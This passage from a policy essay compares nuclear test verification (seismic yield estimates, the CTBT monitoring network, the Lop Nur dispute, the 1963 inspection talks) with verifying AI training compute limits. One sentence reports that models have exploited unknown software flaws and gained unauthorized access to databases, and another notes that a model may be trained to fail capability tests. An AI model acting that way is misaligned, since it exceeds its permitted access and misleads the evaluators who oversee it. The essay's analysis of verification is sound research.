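American seismologists therefore knew about the problem a decade before the limit took effect. Even so, when the two governments began to observe the limit in 1976, the US Air Force center that monitors foreign tests reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the protest. In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers unanimously accepted that it had to correct for Soviet geology. But to be sure they didn't underestimate a Soviet test, they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. With the constants in the table, the full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40 units of magnitude. With only half that correction, a lawful 150-kiloton test would still appear to be 265 kilotons.

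The treaty's protocol included a remedy. It required each side to hand over the yields of past tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites, which would have let the other side work out the right constants. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify, partly because of doubts about verification that the data would have reduced. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

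The dispute involved a second kind of error, because individual estimates scatter around the true value even with the right constants. US officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts can reduce this scatter by combining independent measurements. With n independent methods, each accurate to a factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so combining estimates from three kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two, gives a factor of about 1.5. A wrong constant is worse because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more readings don't correct it.

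Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more. A government planning to cheat can't choose which way the error will go and would have to be lucky every time. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which was campaigning for a complete test ban, but this argument follows from the Pentagon's own error range.

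From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. One presidential advisory committee, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, called the evidence "ambiguous" and in the same sentence found a likely violation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact, but Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for the geology.

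President Reagan wanted to measure yields at the test site. The American method, called CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists monitored an American test in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists monitored a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Each side could then compare a yield it had measured up close with the magnitude recorded by distant stations, as needed to determine a and b.

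The experiments indicated that US intelligence had systematically overestimated Soviet yields, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to 0. A US negotiator in the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* attributes the vote to the strong verification measures, which both sides had already tried out.

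The close-up method was not exact either. CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the 150-kiloton limit by the United States, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet instruments had measured a permitted 140. The experiment also did not prove that every earlier Soviet test was legal. With the best available correction, estimates for a few are still above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random scatter would explain. Ifft writes that it remains unknown whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, and that the United States may have done so by accident.

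### Estimating the size of a training run

A developer can count the operations in a training run from its own logs. Outsiders have to estimate them, usually by multiplying four quantities:

C = N × P × U × t.

N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each in operations per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. U is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

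The manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed, and purchase records or the size of a building's power supply give a rough idea of the number of chips. Utilization is harder to judge from outside.

| Utilization | Total after 90 days, in FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 58 |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 39 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 23 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 | 19 |

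An analyst who knows only that utilization is between 20 and 60 percent faces a threefold uncertainty, about as large as the error from using Nevada's constants in Kazakhstan. In practice, the range for a well-run project is narrower. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest of its Llama 3 models. But errors in the inputs multiply, so if the analyst assumes 40 percent utilization when the true figure is 50, and also undercounts both the chips and the days by a sixth, the real total is 1.8 times the estimate.

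Numerical precision complicates a limit based on counting operations. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because each operation handles less information. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore double its count of operations without doubling what the model learns.

A second way to estimate the compute used in a training run is from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters that trains on 25 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This method provides an independent check on the first estimate, as a second kind of seismic wave does for a bomb's estimated yield, but developers usually keep the parameter and token counts confidential.

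Splitting a run across sites makes its chips harder to count. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. At the speed and utilization above, one such site would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and twenty would match the big cluster.

They also describe how an operator could show, without measuring the forbidden run, that the cluster had too little computing time left for it. The cluster in the example has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and at 40 percent utilization a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million. If the operator can account for more than 147 million chip-hours of other work, the remainder isn't enough for the run. A careful verifier would assume that a cheat might reach 60 percent utilization, and so would want proof of 170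 million chip-hours of other work.

### The thresholds now in force

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's rules for such models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

In the United States the thresholds are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with very similar scope, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027,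 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its requirement for outside audits begins a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them.

The cluster in the example would pass the European threshold in less than three days and the Californian one in 29, but neither law would stop it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the three state laws as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and the EU likewise attaches duties to a large model instead of forbidding it. A run above 10^26 FLOP therefore brings paperwork and scrutiny, rather than breaking a treaty as a nuclear test above 150 kilotons did. Rough measurement is good enough for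 these thresholds, but it would not be for a treaty that used the same numbers as ceilings, because a factor-of-two error would then be grounds for accusing another government of cheating.

### Why a number of operations goes out of date

A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, about 4.2 trillion joules, so a 150-kiloton explosion has the same physical effect now as in 1974. A FLOP is also a fixed unit, but the capability a developer can get from 10^25 FLOPs keeps changing.

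Better algorithms are one cause. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, about 23 times less. The paper's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the three-year reduction could be anywhere from 6-fold to nearly 150-fold. A regulator who wanted to keep the threshold at the same level of capability would have to lower it sharply, but wouldn't know by how much.

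In Europe, the political pressure has been in the other direction. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold in July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026 tens of models were about to cross it, and the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. There are good reasons to move the threshold either way. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, and a rule meant for the few most advanced models catches many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms let models that would once have been above the threshold fall below it. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the figure for algorithmic and hardware improvements, but these call for opposite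 changes unless lawmakers first decide whether the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day or a fixed level of danger.

Computation after the main training run is another difficulty. Developers improve a finished model with further training, such as rewarding it for solving problems correctly. A law can count this later work, as California's does. Computation at the time of use, when a model works through a problem at length before answering, is harder to deal with. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters that writes 10 million tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than a ten-millionth of the 90-day run above. Even if the law counted this computation, a user could run the model a thousand times longer, and perhaps solve problems it would otherwise fail, without noticeably raising the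 total. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may later have to cover use and post-training as well.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the most awkward case for a training limit. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues further trained an openly available 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 10^19 FLOP by the formula above. On competition mathematics, the resulting model outperformed o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from a few months before. Training the original model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameters-and-tokens method, so the two rounds of training together stayed below the European threshold.

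The experiment shows that a developer can acquire some abilities with very little compute once another developer has developed them. It doesn't show that anyone can copy a leading model in half an hour, because Muennighoff and colleagues started from a capable model and tested theirs on a narrow range of tasks. A ceiling on training would still delay the first model with a given ability, but it would do much less to stop others from catching up afterwards.

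The kiloton limit also lost importance over time, but more slowly than a compute limit does. By the time the 1974 treaty entered into force, more accurate missiles had reduced the need for high-yield warheads, and designers had become better at extrapolating from small tests to large ones. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the limit, which had never meant much for arms control, came to mean even less. A kiloton still measured the same amount of energy, but it mattered less militarily. This change took more than a decade, and designers never learned to get a 500-kiloton blast from a 150-kiloton bomb. AI developers do something close to that when they match last year's performance with a fraction of the compute.

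### Compute as a filter, and limits on capability

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so the authorities can act in advance. The threshold also spares the great majority of developers, whose runs are far smaller, and officials can apply it without judging what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart choose a compute limit for much the same reason. They would prefer an agreement that allows development only with a convincing case that it is safe, but they think the field understands AI safety too poorly to define such a case, so they use the size of the training run instead. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked on the report, also states its limits in FLOP.

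A limit on measured capability would address the danger directly. A rule might apply to any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, however much compute was used to train it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already done this and have gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Better algorithms and distillation would not weaken such a limit, because it would also cover small models with the forbidden ability.

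But capability is much harder to measure than yield. Seismologists could calibrate their formula against explosions of known size. Nobody has a reference model whose true abilities are known, so a low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers prompted it badly or that the developer trained it to fail. The score may also become outdated once users give the model better tools or more time. And the test comes after training, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. Scher and Thiergart add that a foreign verifier would have to be sure it was testing the right model, without either side exposing its secrets, and that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage.

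Regulators can avoid some of these problems by using a compute threshold to choose which developers must have their models tested, then using the results to determine what those developers may do next. European law partly follows this approach, since crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model on other evidence. Any such filter can miss small models that should be tested, and distillation makes this more common. The filter therefore works best if the threshold is well below the level that worries regulators, though this means testing many harmless models.

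A third option is to limit how a developer divides its compute, rather than the size of a single run. On December 8, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill, SB 27, that would limit the share of its compute a very large developer may use for frontier AI research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the share would cover training, experiments and running AI agents. A developer would gain nothing by splitting a run into pieces, and the percentage would stay meaningful as algorithms improve. But a developer could raise its permitted total by buying more chips to serve customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

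### A limit of zero

The CTBT sets no yield threshold. Its parties need to know whether a nuclear explosion took place, and the constants a and b no longer decide whether it was legal. This removes the argument over whether a test was 140 or 160 kilotons but introduces one over what counts as an explosion.

The treaty doesn't define the term. The US government decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, according to the official analysis that FAS reproduces in *Article I*. "Zero yield" can't mean zero nuclear energy, because the same analysis lists lawful activities that can release it, such as subcritical experiments, certain research reactors and laser fusion experiments with millimeter-sized fuel pellets. Under the US interpretation, a weapons experiment is banned if its chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, even briefly.

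Hydronuclear experiments are the hard cases. They cross that line for an instant and may release less energy than the chemical explosive around them, and they are very hard to detect. Khalturin and colleagues give a formula for the strongest signal an explosion in hard rock can produce. Under that formula, a blast equal to 100 kilograms of TNT has a magnitude of at most 1.7, compared with about 6.1 for a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk, which means it moves the ground less than one ten-thousandth as much.

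C. Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, used this to argue against ratification. He told the Senate that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero while other countries tested up to the limit of detection. In the same hearings, which FAS recounts, the physicist Sidney Drell replied that monitoring would reveal any testing that might undercut American security in time for the country to respond. Both could be right about detection, but they disagreed about whether tests too small to detect are of any use to the country conducting them.

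In 2019 part of the US intelligence community concluded that Russia was conducting very low-yield tests. According to podcast summaries in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Under Secretary of State Tom DiNanno accused China in February 2026 of conducting low-yield tests, including one on June 22, 2020. He said China had decoupled the tests, which means setting off the devices in large cavities to muffle the signal. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, calls universal compliance with zero yield essential. But a government that defined "explosion" more narrowly than Washington does could conduct a hydronuclear experiment and say it had complied.

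Zero is a natural limit for nuclear tests, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Training runs have no comparable threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A ban on all training would cover even student exercises, so an AI prohibition needs either a numerical limit or a category of banned activity. SB 27 uses a category. The largest developers could not use a frontier model internally to automate frontier AI research until a set period had passed since its weights last changed. Applying that rule would not require counting operations, but the developer and the state would have to agree on what "frontier AI research" includes.

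## Detecting violations from a distance

When a state explodes a nuclear weapon, some of the energy travels through rock, water or air to places the state doesn't control, where other governments can record it. The states that signed the CTBT have built a worldwide network to detect these signals, the International Monitoring System. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the network provisionally, although the treaty is not in force.

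### Four ways to sense an explosion

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 of these 337 facilities as certified and operating.

| Method | Stations when complete | What the instruments record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves through the ground |
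| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80, plus the 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Eleven stations are enough for the oceans because sound travels extremely well in seawater. In 2019 one of them recorded the eruption of an underwater volcano from about 16,000 kilometers away. Seismic stations are the main means of detecting underground tests. The primary stations send data continuously, and the auxiliary stations send it on request from Vienna.

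Local institutions operate the stations under contract, so a country may host instruments that monitor its own behavior. Each station digitally signs its data to guard against forgery, and the equipment cabinets have devices that detect tampering. A host can still withhold data. A 2020 US State Department report described China as blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026).

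In Vienna, computers match signals from different stations and produce lists of probable events about one and a half, four and six hours behind real time. Each list includes data that arrived too late for the one before. The CTBTO explains that analysts then check the last list because the software sometimes assigns a signal to the wrong event. Graham and Le Bras report in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that, over the first two decades, analysts threw out about half of the computer's events and added many it had missed. An event enters the daily bulletin only if at least three primary stations detected it. The bulletin listed 666,465 events from 2000 to 2020, or about 87 a day, most of them natural.

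Member states receive both the raw data and the analyses. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the protocol leaves the final judgment about an event to these states. The CTBTO doesn't rule on whether anyone has broken the treaty.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts first work out where the event happened and how deep it was. They calculate the location from the times at which the waves reached different stations. They estimate the depth from an echo, which is energy that goes up from the source, bounces off the surface and arrives shortly after the direct wave. A longer delay means a deeper source. Nobody can place a bomb 30 kilometers down, so an event at that depth is natural.

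Seismologists can tell shallow explosions from shallow earthquakes by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, which mostly produces compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side, and strong waves along the Earth's surface. North Korea's test of September 2017 had a magnitude of 6.1 measured from waves through the Earth's interior but only 4.9 measured from surface waves. An earthquake that measured 6.1 from interior waves would normally produce much stronger surface waves.

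Mines and quarries also set off explosions. Infrasound stations can pick up many of these blasts because they shake the air as well as the ground. But seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. For that, analysts need radioactive material that has escaped from the site. An expert-reviewed report on an air sample is ready about three days after collection, according to the CTBTO. Analysts then use weather data to trace where the air may have come from.

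The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the smallest, which had a magnitude of 4.1, in 2006. After the February 2013 test, only the CTBTO detected radioactive gases it could attribute to the explosion, and it did so 55 days later, at a station in Japan. Nobody doubted that test because North Korea had announced it, but a government that denied testing could have kept denying it for nearly two months.

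### How small an explosion the network can detect

The CTBTO (2026) says the network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. That is about half the one kiloton the stations were meant to detect.

Graham and Le Bras approach the question through earthquakes, whose number in their data falls about 21-fold for each additional unit of magnitude. Below magnitude 3.9, the bulletin contains fewer events than this pattern predicts, so the network is missing some. Using the constants from Khalturin and colleagues, magnitude 3.9 corresponds to about 185 tonnes at Semipalatinsk and 940 tonnes in Nevada. The conversion is rough for explosions this small, but the official figure of 500 tonnes lies between the two.

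The same pattern makes lowering the threshold laborious. If it holds at smaller magnitudes, there are about 34 events of magnitude 2.75 or more for every one of 3.9 or more, and analysts would have to rule out nearly all of them.

Near known test sites, analysts can slide the recording of an old explosion along a new record and look for a match. This works even where the new signal is almost lost in noise, because waves that follow the same path through the Earth have nearly the same shape. A 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, quoted by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, says that this may reveal explosions of a few tons or less. The preprint *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* recommends the technique because routine processing is not sensitive enough to detect a weapon-sized explosion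 in a cavity. But the technique requires a recording of an earlier explosion nearby, and analysts may find a signal that is still too weak to identify.

### The dispute over Lop Nur

On February 6, 2026, Under Secretary of State DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on June 22, 2020. The accusation concerned a signal of this kind. The same day, the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test. China called the charge "completely groundless".

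On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, presented the American evidence. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometers away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Floyd then said that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes, and that these data alone were not enough to assess the cause with confidence.

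Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in the second statement. The statements are compatible, because a signal too weak to classify does not have the characteristics of a nuclear test or any other event. But someone reading only the first could easily think the instruments had recorded nothing.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as one would expect from an explosion. But an earthquake sends out shear waves unevenly, so a station in the wrong direction may receive few of them. Seismologists normally deal with this by comparing stations on different sides of the event, but here they had only one station. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. According to Osugi, it estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. For magnitude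 2.75, the Semipalatinsk constants give a little over 5 tonnes and the Nevada constants about 36, so this estimate also depends on which site's calibration is used.

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) is more inclined to believe the charge. Its paper *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) places the event beneath the test site and interprets the second signal as the collapse of the underground chamber where the bomb exploded. This account fits poorly with the CTBTO's coordinates, which put the two events about 60 kilometers apart and, by Osugi's estimate, more than 100 kilometers from the test site. Locations for such weak signals may be far off, so the coordinates don't disprove a collapse, but errors that large would also prevent the data from placing the event under the test site.

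SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be too large for the chemical explosions in lawful weapons experiments, and that a nuclear explosion is therefore likely. This argument is partly circular, because SWP gets to 200 tons or more only by assuming that China muffled the blast. The State Department's estimate from the signal is 10 tons, which is small enough for a chemical explosion if the blast wasn't muffled.

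Other evidence has not settled the matter. No one has announced finding radioactive material from the event. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They note that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnel without visible signs. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether Washington had intelligence beyond the seismic data. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), no one had independently confirmed the accusation as of October 2026. The treaty provides for on-site inspection in such cases, but only once it is in force.

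### Why a muffled explosion is hard to identify

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits against the rock, and much of the shock passes into the ground. In a decoupled test, the bomb explodes in a large cavity. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them over a wide area, so the rock flexes instead of shattering. The pressure depends on the energy divided by the volume, so a bomb ten times as powerful needs a cavity with roughly ten times the volume.

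A 2012 report by the US National Academies, cited by Liang, puts the greatest reduction on record at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and gives a factor of 20 to 40 for harder rock. Experts disagree on which figure applies to Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang writes that China conducted its earlier tests there in granite and other rock.

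| Yield that the signal suggests | Actual yield at a factor of 20 | At a factor of 40 | At a factor of 70 (salt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes (NORSAR's lowest) | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| 10 tonnes (State Department) | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| 15 tonnes (NORSAR's highest) | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |

So if the event was a muffled nuclear test, its yield could have been anywhere from 60 tonnes to about a kiloton. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help designers improve warheads and prove compact ones. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether China cheated or, if it did, how much it gained.

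A state that hides a test in a chamber also takes risks. Designers must predict the yield before they dig, and they are sometimes wrong. Rodgers and Bermudez cite a 1957 American safety test that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. Gas may also leak. A state planning one small test might accept these risks, but they add up over a series of tests.

On September 30, 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to study decoupled explosions. NNSA (2026) reports that seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for gases and added tracers recorded the results, which scientists will use to test their models. Like the joint measurements of 1988, such experiments are valuable because the scientists know exactly what exploded. They may show which features of a signal remain detectable after decoupling weakens it. They can't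 reveal much about the 2020 event, however, because the rock in Nevada is different and nobody had gas samplers or electromagnetic sensors beside the Chinese tunnels.

### Radio interference reveals itself

States need no comparable network to detect unauthorized use of a radio frequency. A transmitter causes harm only when its signal is strong enough to disrupt reception, so anyone it harms has already received the signal. A broadcaster, for example, knows there is interference when its audience hears a foreign station.

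The injured party has to locate the source of the interference. Engineers turn a directional antenna until the signal is strongest, repeat this at another place, and see where the two bearings cross on a map. Intermittent interference takes longer to trace, and a government may deny that a transmitter is its own. Still, a radio station gains little by hiding. If it reduces its power until its neighbors can't detect it, it has usually stopped harming them.

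A nuclear test differs in this respect, because its military value lies in the measurements that scientists take beside the bomb. Exploding the bomb in a cavity muffles the shock that reaches other countries but leaves those measurements intact, so a state can reduce the chance of detection and still benefit from cheating. The same is true of AI training, which produces a file that is useful even if no other country notices anything.

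### What outsiders can see of a data center

Large AI data centers are easy to see from a distance. They take months or years to build, need their own substations or generators, and have rows of cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst who counts the cooling units and knows their type can estimate how much power the site is designed to use. Building permits, applications to electricity companies, and chip makers' sales records provide further checks.

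Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment alone. If each chip and its share of the servers and network draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is enough for about 630,000 chips. At the speed and utilization used earlier to estimate the size of a training run, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five days. Outsiders can thus tell with fair confidence that a site is capable of a very large run.

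Satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a new model. A company may use the same chips to train a model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, and the building looks the same from above in each case. Seismologists can tell explosions from earthquakes because the two move rock differently, but training a model and serving customers both consist of arithmetic, and both give off heat that warms air and water.

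A nuclear test releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second, which sends a detectable pulse through the Earth. A data center drawing 946 megawatts uses as much energy as a 500-tonne explosion about every 37 minutes, but it releases that energy steadily as heat, which disperses within a short distance. It also produces nothing like the radioactive gases that can prove an explosion was nuclear. The closest counterpart to those gases is the finished model. Outsiders may be able to tell from its abilities how much computing went into it, but only if the developer lets them use it.

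In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results, and the site's power draw may rise and fall in step. Someone reading the site's electricity meter might recognize the pattern, but it would not be visible from a satellite. Operators also already have a reason to smooth out these swings, because they strain the grid.

Spreading training over many sites makes remote detection harder still, because each site looks more like an ordinary data center. Lawful data centers also far outnumber forbidden training runs, so suspicion based on size alone would mostly fall on lawful ones.

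Governments have other sources, such as intercepted messages and employees who talk, and these may be the most likely way to uncover a secret run. But a government that accuses another on such evidence often can't publish it without exposing the source. SWP accepts this as a reason Washington has said little about Lop Nur, leaving other countries to judge the case from one weak signal. To learn more without spies, a verifier needs access to the site or the chips.

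### Whether the news comes in time

| What happens | When outsiders can first know | What a response can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test above the threshold | Within hours | The tester keeps its data, but rivals can react before it builds new weapons |
| Radio interference | At once | The harm ends when the transmitter stops |
| Construction of a large data center | Months or years before it opens | Governments can negotiate, object or hold back chips |
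| Forbidden training run in an existing data center | Perhaps never | Once the run ends, the developer has the weights and can copy them |

A delay of hours in detecting a nuclear test matters less than it seems, because turning the information from a single test into new weapons takes years. Even a slow response can deprive the violator of much of the advantage. Weak signals take longer to resolve. The United States publicized its accusation over Lop Nur more than five and a half years after the event.

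With AI the order is reversed. Outsiders learn early that a state will be able to train a very large model, but they may not learn that it has done so until the model appears, if it ever does. The developer can use the model without years of manufacturing, because the chips that trained it can also run it. A five-year delay in detection would be far too long. In the earlier model with a decisive lead, restraint broke down once detection took more than about thirteen months.

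An agreement that relied only on outside observation would therefore have to limit how much computing capacity a state may build, because construction is the only stage others can see in time to stop. This would demand much more of states than a ban on certain training runs, since the same data centers also serve hospitals, banks and other AI users. States that want to keep the capacity and ban only particular uses of it will have to allow inspections inside their data centers.

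## Inspections and the secrets they expose

In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union three times a year to check for underground nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven. Both governments said they wanted to ban every kind of test, but they never agreed on inspections, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

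### Three visits or seven

Seismologists could detect many underground disturbances from outside the Soviet Union, but they couldn't always tell an earthquake from an explosion. Inspections were meant to settle the doubtful cases by sending a team to the source of the signal. The United States at first insisted on 12 to 20 inspections a year, then on 8 to 10. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Secretary of State Dean Rusk testified that a lower estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes had allowed the United States to come down to seven.

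Suppose 50 unexplained events occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose events at random, three visits have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits have a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but neither quota would guarantee finding a test. Rusk wanted enough risk of discovery to deter cheating, and confidence that any undetected tests would be too minor to change the military balance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. That is largely right, although the earthquake estimate shows that seismology also influenced the American number.

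A misunderstanding made the bargaining harder. The US negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side understood that Washington would accept two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev therefore thought he was accepting an American offer, but then learned that there was no such offer.

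The governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the number of visits and leave the details for later, while Washington first wanted to know how the parties would choose events, how large an area a team could search and for how long, because seven visits under bad rules might be worth less than three under good ones. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this an impasse in a joint letter to Khrushchev, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

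The Soviet fear of spying lay behind both disputes. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the inspectors' journey, so long as they could confirm where they were and search the agreed area. In July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer allow even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to those of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. The three governments agreed instead to a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, because it needed no inspections.

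The US ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had predicted such a refusal a year earlier. In a message reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversations, he wrote that Khrushchev feared Americans would locate his missiles but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness." Secrecy can't explain everything, because Khrushchev had the same weakness to hide when he offered inspections in December 1962 as when he withdrew the offer in July 1963. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24*, Kennedy told the German chancellor that the real problem was probably China's opposition to a test ban, and that Khrushchev was also offended over the Dean affair.

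### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse inspections because the access that would reassure a rival would also show it where and how to attack, or how weak they are. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to reassure the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. Many scholars attribute the rarity of arms control to the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could remove the fear by letting its rival inspect.

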